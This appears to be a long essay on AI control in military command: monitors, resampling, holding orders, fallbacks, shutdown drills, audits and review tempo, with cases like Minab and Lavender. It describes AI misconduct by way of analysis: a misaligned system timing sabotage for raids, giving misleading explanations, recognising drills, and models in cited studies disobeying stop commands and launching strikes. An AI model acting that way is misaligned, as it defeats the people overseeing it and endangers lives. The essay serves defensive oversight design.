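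A model can also be consistent in opposite ways in different situations. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing. If the colonel tested her system only on quiet nights, she could conclude that harmful draws almost never happen, then face a night when nearly all of them are harmful. Small changes to the request also matter. When Touchent told Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, which it presumably did anyway, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37% of runs.

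Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control much of this escalation. They repeated part of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, running it ten times under each treatment. Cutting the randomness setting from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48% and narrowed its range from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. A short instruction to think about de-escalation reduced the average by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

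Their result is encouraging for models that escalate by accident, but they tested only one small model, so it may not generalize. It is less helpful against a misaligned system. If most of the system's draws are harmful, reducing the randomness will probably make it produce the harmful order more reliably and give the colonel fewer different draws to compare. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that their game did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so they could not tell whether the calmer model was a better commander.

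### Timid choices and broken plans

If the program takes several draws and sends the order with the lowest suspicion score, it will tend to choose timid orders. This removes rare harmful orders, but it removes rare good ones just as effectively if they also score as suspicious. Suppose the system proposes a bold plan, such as a feint with empty lorries, in 30% of draws and an ordinary plan in the rest, and the monitor scores every bold plan as more suspicious than any ordinary one. With a single draw, the colonel gets a bold plan 30% of the time. With five draws, she gets one only when all five are bold, which happens 0.24% of the time.

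If the colonel's program always sends the cautious order, an enemy who learns this could take advantage of it. Something similar happened in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline. It announced restraint and then acted with restraint, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. However, these are small numbers, the deadlines came with different scenarios, and winning a simulated nuclear crisis is a poor measure of good judgement.

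The program could select for quality instead. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a planning tool that generates eight candidate enemy responses to a fixed plan and returns the one with the highest quality score. Scoring the colonel's orders would require judging strategic merit, which a weaker monitor does badly. The colonel could let the program choose the least suspicious candidate for routine matters and have an officer choose when the candidates differ in their basic idea.

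Resampling can also break a plan whose parts depend on each other, even when each order is harmless by itself. Take the feint that sends empty lorries down the eastern road while the real convoy uses the western one. The monitor passes the convoy order and flags the feint, so the program resamples only the feint. The new order may come from an equally good plan with the roads reversed, which would send the empty lorries west and lead the enemy's drones to the real convoy.

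The risk of mismatched orders grows quickly with the number of orders. If a plan has two equally good versions and five linked orders, and the program draws each order separately, all five come from the same version only one time in 16. Redrawing the whole plan avoids the mismatch but takes longer, and crews may have carried out some of the orders by then. The program can also show the system which orders are already in force. That keeps the replacement compatible with them, but if the earlier orders were part of a harmful plan, the replacement has to fit that plan too.

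### Getting a second opinion

A second opinion can catch some of the consistent errors that resampling misses, because it doesn't depend on the system's own habits. But honest sources often disagree. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation, though none did on the pursuit of nuclear weapons. In a wargame described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), human players and simulated players run by language models agreed on only about half of the 21 possible actions.

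Suppose an honest adviser would choose differently from the system on half of its sound orders and on 95% of its harmful ones. A disagreement then multiplies the odds that an order is harmful by 1.9. If one alarm in 210 is real overall, about one in 111 is real when the adviser disagrees. The disagreement gives the colonel some evidence of harm, but far too little to reject the order on that ground alone.

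A second model's agreement can also mislead the colonel, because models share many mistakes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 conflict simulations with three models, and all three chose to strike civilian objects. Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. If the colonel's system proposed striking a civilian warehouse, approval from one of these models would be weak evidence that the strike was lawful.

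A colonel who suspects an order from the system can get more from a staff officer by asking a narrower question than "What would you do?" The officer may honestly disagree with an order even when it is sound. The officer can often do more with "What would have to be true for this order to be right?" An unexplained withdrawal, for instance, is right if an enemy strike is coming, and the officer can call the intelligence cell to check. If the colonel wants an independent plan, the officer should write it before seeing the system's order, so that the order doesn't influence the plan meant to check it.

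### When to hold an order

An office can usually hold a suspicious payment and leave the money where it was, but a military command has no such neutral default, because the enemy keeps moving while an order is on hold. A convoy that stops on an open road may be in more danger than one that drives on or turns back. If the order is to switch off a radar because a missile is homing in on it, holding the order means the crew keeps transmitting. A misaligned system could even do harm through the holds themselves, if the most urgent of its sound orders looked suspicious and were held.

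The colonel therefore has to decide in advance what happens during a hold on each kind of order. A convoy might continue to the next covered stop, and the battery captain might decide about the radar. Each hold also needs a time limit and a rule for whether the order then goes out, lapses or passes to the fallback.

A flagged order is worth holding if the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected loss from delay. Let p be the probability that the order is harmful, H the harm that holding it would avoid if it is, and C the loss from delaying it if it is sound. The order should then be held when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when H/C > (1 − p)/p.

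If only one in 210 flagged orders is harmful, holding all of them delays 209 sound orders to stop one harmful one. Holding them is therefore justified only if carrying out the harmful order would do more than 209 times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

Suppose the monitor flags an order to take four interceptors from the northern battery, leaving it at its minimum of 12. The colonel values the airfield as much as 300 interceptors. If the order is harmful, she thinks it raises the chance of losing the airfield by ten percentage points, which is as bad as losing 30 interceptors. On a quiet night, the loss from a delay is perhaps a tenth of an interceptor. The harm is 300 times that loss, so she should hold the order. During a raid, the same delay might be as bad as losing a whole interceptor. The harm is then only 30 times the loss from delay, so she should let the order through.

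That conclusion changes if a misaligned system would save its harmful orders for the raid. If one alarm in five is real that night, the threshold falls from 209 to 4, and she should hold the order after all. The right decision therefore depends on how likely betrayal is during the raid, and she can't learn that from her records. She might hold only orders that could lose the airfield, and accept some delay to them during raids.

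H includes only the harm that holding prevents. If the officers who examine held orders would catch only half of the harmful ones, H falls from 30 interceptors to 15. Even on the quiet night, the harm avoided is then only 150 times the harm from delay, which is too little to justify holding. A hold is useful only if someone can use the time to find information the monitor did not have.

### What a fallback needs

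The colonel may sometimes doubt the whole system, for example after several alarms in an hour that nobody can explain. Holding individual orders won't help much then. She needs someone else to command the sector.

How readily she can do that depends on how good the replacement is. Suppose a betrayal would lose her the airfield, which is worth 300 interceptors, and a loyal system would save 15 more interceptors during a raid than a well-practised staff. Handing over to the staff is worthwhile if the probability of betrayal that night is above 4.8%. If the staff are out of practice and the system would save 60 more, the threshold rises to 16.7%. Between those two probabilities, she would be right to switch the system off only if her staff were well practised.

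Staff can lose their skill without anyone noticing. Her sector produces 400 orders a day, and her officers now see about eight of them, all chosen because they look odd. They practice judging strange orders but not building an ordinary night's plan from stock counts and road reports. If postings last two years, there may be nobody on the staff two years after the system takes over who has run the sector without it.

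Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recommends that operators practise essential functions without the AI, so that they don't become so dependent on it that they can't withdraw its authority. The colonel might have her staff run every tenth night without the AI. Choosing quiet nights would limit the damage from their mistakes but would teach them little about raids, so they would need simulated raids as well.

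The staff also need current information from outside the system: the loading crews' counts, the batteries' own radar pictures, and a list of every order the crews have received but not yet carried out, with the purpose of each. Without that list, they might cancel the feint and expose the real convoy.

Even with good information, the staff will take over in the middle of a plan they didn't make. They can make this easier by preparing a simple plan each evening that crews can follow at short notice. It might leave all interceptors where they are, stop convoys at covered points and use guns first against drones. It will usually be worse than the system's plan, but the crews will know it, and nobody will have to invent it during a raid.

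### Withdrawing authority in time

Taking away an AI system's authority can fail even when everyone believes it has worked. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its right to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the change, but a software agent that the system had given part of the work keeps issuing orders through another service. In the colonel's sector, a suspension has to reach both batteries, the depot, any agents working for the system and any queued orders. She also needs confirmation from equipment that the system can't alter.

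The article divides the response into detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the instruction and confirming its effect. Suppose these steps take the colonel 60, 90, 30 and 60 seconds. A missile that is six minutes away when the trouble starts will be two minutes away when her staff take over. The average time isn't enough to go by, because a process that usually takes four minutes but takes eight on one night in ten will fail on one night in ten.

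Most public examples of containment come from laboratories, which have more time to respond than military commands do. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute's agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was reasonably fast for a laboratory, but a raid could be over in an hour.

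The colonel shouldn't rely on the system to obey an order to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. She can instead cut the system's data links and have the crews reject any order that carries its signature. If she doubts only the stock count, she can withdraw only the system's power to move interceptors and let it keep directing fire at drones.

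By November 2023, according to Eurasia Review, 47 states had endorsed a declaration on military AI that commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Each force needs to test whether it can do so. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The article adds that the drill must include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

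The colonel could run the drill halfway through a busy exercise, with orders already in the queue, and have her staff take over without warning. After 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. She would need about 300 drills without a failure to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%. She can test the links and the crews' signature checks separately, and far more often than the whole handover. A system that recognises a drill may also be more likely to stop than it would be in a real raid, which is another reason to test whether she can cut it off rather than whether it stops when told to.

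Afterwards she has to decide when to give the system its authority back. Restarting it doesn't explain what went wrong, and Eurasia Review argues that restoring authority deserves as much discipline as removing it. How long she can investigate first depends on how long her staff can run the sector without the system. If they can manage for two weeks, she can wait for an answer, but if they can manage for only one night, she will have to restore the system by the next evening, whatever the investigation has found.

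## Auditing orders after they have been carried out

Auditors choose a sample of orders that the crews have carried out, read the record of each one and decide whether it was sound. Unlike the colonel's investigation of a suspended system, an audit doesn't require a reason to doubt the system. Auditors can spend hours on an order that the monitor scored in seconds, and they know how it turned out, but they are too late to stop it.

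An audit can find harmful orders, so that commanders can replace the system or repair some of the damage. It can deter such orders if the system behaves better because it may be audited. It can also improve later checks by showing commanders what their monitor misses. An audit that does one of these things well may do the others badly.

### What a 5% sample finds

Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of orders and recognise 60% of the harmful ones they examine. They then have a 3% chance of catching any particular harmful order. Their chance of catching at least one is 26% after ten harmful orders (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and 95% after a hundred. In general, if auditors examine a fraction *a* of orders at random and recognise a fraction *d* of the harmful ones they examine, their chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful orders is 1 − (1 − *ad*)ⁿ.

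Random audits are suited to catching small, repeated sabotage. A system that wastes a few interceptors a night has to do so many times before it matters, and it risks discovery each time. But if a system leaves an airfield undefended with a single order during a raid, a random audit has only a 3% chance of catching it. The real chance of discovery is higher because the loss of an airfield would prompt an investigation anyway, but that investigation would come too late to save the airfield.

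The 95% figure assumes that auditors have an independent 60% chance of recognising each harmful order they examine. They may instead always recognise some kinds of sabotage and never others. If 60% of kinds are recognisable and the system repeats one kind a hundred times, the chance of catching it is about 60%. Examining more orders would barely help, though auditors with different expertise might.

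Rare sabotage is also hard to find by sampling. The general's five sectors produce 2,000 orders a day, so a 5% sample means 100 audits a day. With his original figures, one harmful order gets past the monitor about every 100 days, and the auditors would catch one about every nine years. Even if the auditors found nothing in 100 days, the true rate could still be as high as one harmful order in 2,000, or one a day.

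The general can get more from the same number of audits by choosing orders according to their stakes. Suppose ten of the colonel's 400 daily orders could affect whether the airfield or the town is lost. With 20 audits a day, auditors can examine all ten of those and ten of the other 390. They would catch 60% of harmful orders in the dangerous group and about 1.5% in the rest. A misaligned system that knew this would carry out its sabotage through orders that nobody had classed as dangerous.

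### Inspection games and deterrence

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. An inspector can check only some of what another party does, and the other party gains by breaking the rules when nobody is checking. If the inspector is predictable, the other party breaks the rules wherever the inspector won't look. The colonel's auditors should therefore pick some of what they check at random, and only after the orders have gone out, using a method the system can't read or predict.

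Suppose the system gains G from a harmful order if nobody notices and incurs a penalty L if the auditors catch it, which happens with probability q. The order isn't worth giving if qL > (1 − q)G. At a 3% chance of discovery, the penalty has to be more than 32 times the gain. If auditors examined every order and still recognised 60% of the harmful ones, a penalty of two thirds of the gain would be enough.

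The inspector has incentives too. If the inspected party never breaks the rules, inspections look like a waste of money, but cutting them makes breaking the rules worthwhile again. In the usual solution, both sides act partly at random and some violations continue. A general who has seen two years of clean audits will be under pressure to move the auditors to other work, even if the audits caused the clean results.

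The penalty L is unclear for an AI system. An officer caught sabotaging a battery could lose their career or go to prison. The colonel can have her system retrained or withdrawn, but whether that would deter it depends on its aims. A system with a long-term aim has something to lose, but it also has the most reason to wait for an order so decisive that discovery afterwards won't matter. So audits might prevent small acts of sabotage without making a large betrayal less likely.

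Audits may not deter other misaligned systems. A system that aims to lose the airfield tonight can still achieve that if it is withdrawn from service tomorrow. A system that has simply learned to keep reported losses low may not weigh consequences at all. The colonel can't tell which kind she might have, so she shouldn't reduce her other precautions because she expects audits to deter it.

Audits may be better at deterring carelessness in people. If an officer knows that auditors check whether she opened the road report before signing a convoy order, she has a good reason to open it.

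### What the record must hold

Auditors can judge an order only from what somebody has kept. For each order, the record should hold at least the following:

| Part of the record | What to keep | What auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every report, radar track and stock count the system received, with its source and date | Whether the facts supported the order and were up to date |
| Options | All the options the system showed, and any drafts that resampling discarded | Whether every option shared a harmful feature |
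| Stated reasoning | The system's full explanation | Whether its factual claims were true |
| Order | The exact text, time and recipient, with the version and settings of the model | Whether the crew received what the officer approved |
| Approvals | Who approved the order and when, what they opened, and which warnings they saw or dismissed | Whether anyone really reviewed it |
| Outcome | What the crew did and what followed, from sources outside the system | Whether the order did what it was meant to do |

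The audit record has to contain copies of the system's inputs made at the time, because staff keep correcting databases. An auditor who looks up a road today may find it marked as flooded, even though the system had a report that it was dry. Separate software should write the record, and the system should be unable to edit it.

Auditors can use the colonel's approval times, but not her approval rate, to help judge whether she reads what she signs. If she signed 30 drafts in ten minutes, she spent an average of 20 seconds on each.

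The system's stated reasoning is the least dependable part of the record. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates the order, and training may have rewarded explanations that people found convincing. Researchers have found that models' written reasoning sometimes leaves out information that changed their answers. Even an aligned system can therefore explain its decision incorrectly, and a misaligned one has a motive to do so.

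Auditors can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the system wrote that it sent a convoy east because the western road was blocked. The auditors can submit the same request with the western road open. If the system still sends the convoy east nearly every time, the blocked road was probably not the deciding reason. The auditors need to run each version many times, because even an honest system's answers vary. A system that detects the test may also answer differently than it would in real use.

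### Why a lost battle proves little

A lost battle is weak evidence of sabotage, because good commanders lose battles too. Suppose a loyal system would lose an airfield in 20% of heavy raids. A misaligned system defends it as a loyal system would in nine raids out of ten and deliberately loses the tenth, so it loses the airfield in 28% of raids. If a colonel started with a 5% probability that her system was misaligned, losing the airfield once should raise that probability only to 6.9%.

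Knowing the outcome can also distort an auditor's judgement. A reasonable gamble looks reckless after it fails, and a bad order can escape notice because the enemy made a worse mistake. Auditors can reduce this problem by judging the order from its inputs before they read about the outcome.

Investigators struggle to assign fault even when the commanders are human. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. No AI system is known to have played a part. Loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army's inquiry concluded that radar had not detected the drone and that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, but in sworn statements included in the same report, some soldiers described weak defences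 and concerns that had been ignored.

An official quoted in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* said the inquiry had sought the facts and circumstances of the attack rather than wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach. If an AI system had given the "all clear" in this incident, investigators would have had to decide whether it had missed the drone or ignored it. The announcement and the deaths would be the same in either case, so investigators could tell the two apart only by checking the radar data the system received at the time. If the radar had not detected the drone, those data would clear the system.

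### AI's part in the Minab school strike

The best-documented investigation of an order that AI helped to produce concerns a strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has published no findings about how its software contributed. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

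According to these officials, American records still listed the school site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff at Central Command entered that record into Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software, along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

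AI-enabled software processed the faulty record, and some officers relied on it for a check that it may never have been built to make. The officials' account does not establish that a language model chose the school or suggest that the software pursued an aim of its own. A loyal system could have recommended the same target from the same record. The Minab case therefore shows how well investigators can trace a harmful order to its causes, but not whether they could recognise sabotage.

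A second account seems to conflict with the first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts that information needed checking again, but that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if some officers saw them and others didn't. Whether warnings were missing or dismissed affects both blame and prevention, since better software would address the first problem and a rule about who may dismiss warnings would address the second. A record of which warnings each officer saw would quickly settle the question.

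To find the error, an auditor had to compare Maven's inputs with information that never reached the software. By 2017 walls separated the school from the military compound, and commercial satellite images showed them. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An auditor who read only Maven's inputs, even a complete record of them, might have concluded that the recommendation was reasonable.

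A small audit before the war might have shown that the target database was unreliable, even if it had not included the Minab record. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. Suppose a fifth of the target records were badly out of date. An auditor who compared ten random records with recent images would have had an 89% chance of picking at least one outdated record.

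### How the Minab inquiry has proceeded

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on an Iranian school, according to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation in March. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that a general from outside Central Command would lead it. But Central Command, which had carried out the strike, appointed the investigator and received the findings.

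Armed forces also have a routine procedure for reviewing strikes, called battle damage assessment. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that analysts finished the first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the missiles hit the intended target, within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened.

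Cohen's sources said that Central Command had also "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it. Commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the findings, submitted in April, needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

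That explanation may justify a delay in assigning blame, but it is a weaker reason to withhold practical warnings. Staff didn't need to know who was to blame to learn that the target database might contain schools. Investigators can circulate known faults within days and determine responsibility later.

At least one improvement has been made without a published report. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. An audit should lead to improvements like this, but outsiders can't judge how well the functions work from one anonymous account.

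Outsiders could establish part of what happened without the Pentagon's help. According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything required to confirm that the target was military. They could see what stood on the site from satellite images, but could learn who had seen which warning only from internal records.

By October, officials had considered the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers still intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House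 Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would do little about delays before completion. It would be safer to count from the date of the strike and require an interim report if investigators needed more time.

### The inspector general's review

An inquiry into a single strike depends on procedures that should already exist. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined these procedures in a review, dated 13 May, of the department's 2022 plan for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The inspectors worked between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war with Iran, so the review does not assess Minab or Maven.

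The inspectors rated more than half of the 11 objectives as mostly complete by February 2025. That month two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of the programme. None of the objectives was fully complete at the end of September 2025, the planned finishing date. Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposal by April 2026, but commands had already stopped work, moved staff or lost them.

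Several of the gaps would matter for auditing an AI system. The Joint Staff had set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. So two commands could investigate similar strikes and produce incomparable results. The Joint Staff also hadn't standardised how certain an officer must be before identifying a target. If one headquarters uses "probable" for 60% and another for 90%, an auditor can't tell from the word alone whether an approval was careless.

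The Army had been building a database to hold reports of civilian harm in a common format. Users who tested it found it unusable, and the Army later stopped paying for it. The Intercept (2026) notes that the review came out on the same day the top commander in the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. A working database could have helped corroborate them.

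The inspectors also had trouble checking the progress the department reported. Commands reported their progress through a tracking tool, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office admitted that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors couldn't confirm this because policy officials had refused them access to the tool. Those officials also refused to let them observe a meeting of the committee in charge. An auditor of the colonel's system would have the same problem if the colonel's headquarters decided which logs to hand over.

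Some critics think the review was too lenient. A former Pentagon chief of harm assessments told The Intercept that it was a "whitewash" that played down the destruction of the programme. Just Security, a website on national security law, raises doubts about the office's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and his successor has past ties to the administration. The website also notes that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians. Pressure from the administration would more likely have softened the findings than led the office to report false failures, so the failures that remain in the review are fairly credible.

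The inspectors made two recommendations, and both remained unresolved at publication. One was for a plan to ensure that the department complied with federal law on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy did not agree that such a plan was necessary, and the inspectors had no power to impose one.

The general could give his own auditors more leverage by making the AI system's authority depend on their work. For example, the system's power to move interceptors could lapse if the auditors had not received the month's records, or if the general had not answered a serious finding within 14 days. Officers who wanted to keep using the system would then have a reason to cooperate with the auditors. During a war the general would be tempted to extend every deadline, so only somebody outside his command could be allowed to grant extensions.

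## How operational tempo cuts into review

Auditors can spend days on an order because the crews have already carried it out. An officer who reviews an order beforehand has to finish while it is still useful, and how long that is depends on tempo. A raid shortens the time available and also produces more orders, so officers have more to read and less time for each order.

### Review as a queue

Suppose one officer on the colonel's staff reviews orders before they go to the crews. She takes five minutes on average, so she can clear 12 an hour. If an average of ten arrive each hour, the average order takes 30 minutes to get through, including her review, because orders arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Several may arrive together and wait behind a difficult one, and she can't use the idle minutes beforehand to get ahead.

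If orders arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the officer can clear an average of μ an hour, the average time from an order's arrival to her decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. If she can clear 12 an hour, the average delay is half an hour at ten orders an hour and two hours at 11.5, so a 15% increase in orders quadruples the delay. This standard formula applies when many reviews are short and a few are long. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay at ten orders an hour would be 17.5 minutes. In both cases, the backlog grows without limit when more than 12 orders arrive an hour.

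Review times vary widely around the average. At ten orders an hour, about one order in seven takes more than an hour to clear review, and only 18% clear it within six minutes, the time the colonel might have before a missile arrives. Yet the officer is idle for an average of ten minutes an hour, so a superior might think she can take on more work.

A raid can disrupt review long after it ends. Suppose an officer can review 12 orders an hour and eight arrive in an ordinary hour. If 40 arrive during the hour of the raid, 28 are left waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, she reduces the backlog by only four orders an hour, so clearing it takes about seven hours, by which time many of the orders will be pointless.

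### Ways to shorten the queue

At 11.5 orders an hour, adding a second officer to a shared queue cuts the average delay from two hours to six and a half minutes. But filling that extra seat around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week each. Extra reviewers also don't make individual reviews faster, so about 30% would still take longer than six minutes even if no order had to wait. And when officers divide the orders between them, each sees only part of the plan. One might approve maintenance on the middle radar while the other approves reloading the southern battery at the same hour, and neither would notice the gap in the defences.

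The colonel could instead have her staff review fewer orders. The monitor already does this, so no human reads 392 of her 400 daily orders. Army Cyber Command is making similar choices about its own AI agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying in October that humans still check all the agents' work, but that the command decides daily and weekly which tasks agents could do alone. The command gives agents more autonomy as they demonstrate their abilities, but these demonstrations will show much more about their competence than about their aims.

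Slowing operations would give reviewers more time without adding staff. An attacker can often do this by striking fewer targets a day, though the enemy may use the time to hide its launchers. A defender has much less choice. *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that American air force personnel went through 1,200 "Alarm Red" conditions during the Iran campaign, and Iran decided when those attacks came.

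If the colonel does none of these things, her officer will probably start reading faster. At one minute per order, the officer can clear 60 an hour, and the queue disappears. Every order still gets an approval and delays are short, so the harmful orders the officer misses may be the only sign that the review has changed.

### How fast the strikes came in Iran

American officials have published several counts of targets struck in Operation Epic Fury, the Iran campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports a first-day figure from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Task & Purpose quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, covering the first 96 hours. DefenseScoop reports a count up to 11 March from Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, and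 A News reports one for 38 days of combat missions.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 42 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | about 21 |
| To 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 20 |
| 38 days of combat missions | more than 13,000 | about 14 |

These numbers alone don't show that anyone rushed. If 20 officers had split the first day's 1,000 targets equally and worked around the clock, they could have spent almost half an hour on each, and Central Command has far more than 20 officers. But each strike involves several decisions, about the weapon, the aircraft, the timing and the risk to civilians. Officers also have to review targets they end up rejecting.

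Official statements about speed are harder to interpret. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that AI-enabled systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also credited them with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. A careful check is possible in a process that takes hours but not in one that takes seconds. Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions, but neither he nor Stanley gave a figure for how long an officer spends on each one.

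Automation also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in 2003. Much of what the other 1,980 did was probably routine, but one of them might have known that a building on the target list had become a school.

### Plans in seconds

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants commanders to receive options even faster. Its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It adds that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. The tool is still in development, so the speed is a goal rather than a measured result.

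The Air Force has published some measurements from its DASH experiments, in which teams of developers had about two weeks to build planning tools. In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A major general involved in the programme said some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says instead that the software was about as accurate as humans.

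Both accounts could be right, because the human planners may have made many errors too. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that only 48% of human plans in the third experiment were viable and tactically valid. Humans took about 19 minutes, while the AI tools took less than one, and 97% of the best tools' plans were viable. This compares the best software with typical human performance. The figures are also the Air Force's own early results, from a simulation in which people had to add the weather by hand. Still, they give reason to doubt that a hurried officer would write a better plan than the software. They don't measure the software's aims, since a plan to leave an airfield undefended could also be viable.

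As planning gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time and starts to look like the problem. If a staff takes 16 minutes to plan and an officer takes five to check the result, review accounts for about a quarter of the total. If software plans in eight seconds, the same check accounts for 97%, so nearly all further time savings would have to come from cutting review.

Software can also produce far more plans than anyone can read. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At five minutes each, one officer would need 500 hours to review 6,000 solutions. In practice the software would have to choose the few she sees, and an untrusted system could do harm through that choice.

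### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. One source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" when approving targets, and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man.

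The Israeli military replied that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Both statements could be true, since the military described a requirement and the source described one person's practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, and asks whether anyone analysed a target between the machine's recommendation and the strike. If another analyst had already spent an hour on the evidence, 20 seconds might be enough for a final approval, but if nobody had, those 20 seconds were the whole review.

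The Conversation also cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". That is doubtful for Lavender, which recommended about 37,000 people, according to Opinio Juris. At half an hour each, 50 analysts working 12-hour days could have reviewed them all in about a month. Half an hour may be too little to decide whether someone is a lawful target, and the army might have had to wait for the results. But if the account of 20-second reviews is accurate, the army was short of time partly because it chose not to assign more people or take more weeks.

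### Automation bias and rare mistakes

More time helps only if officers use it to question the system's output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to distrust a system's advice even when it is good.

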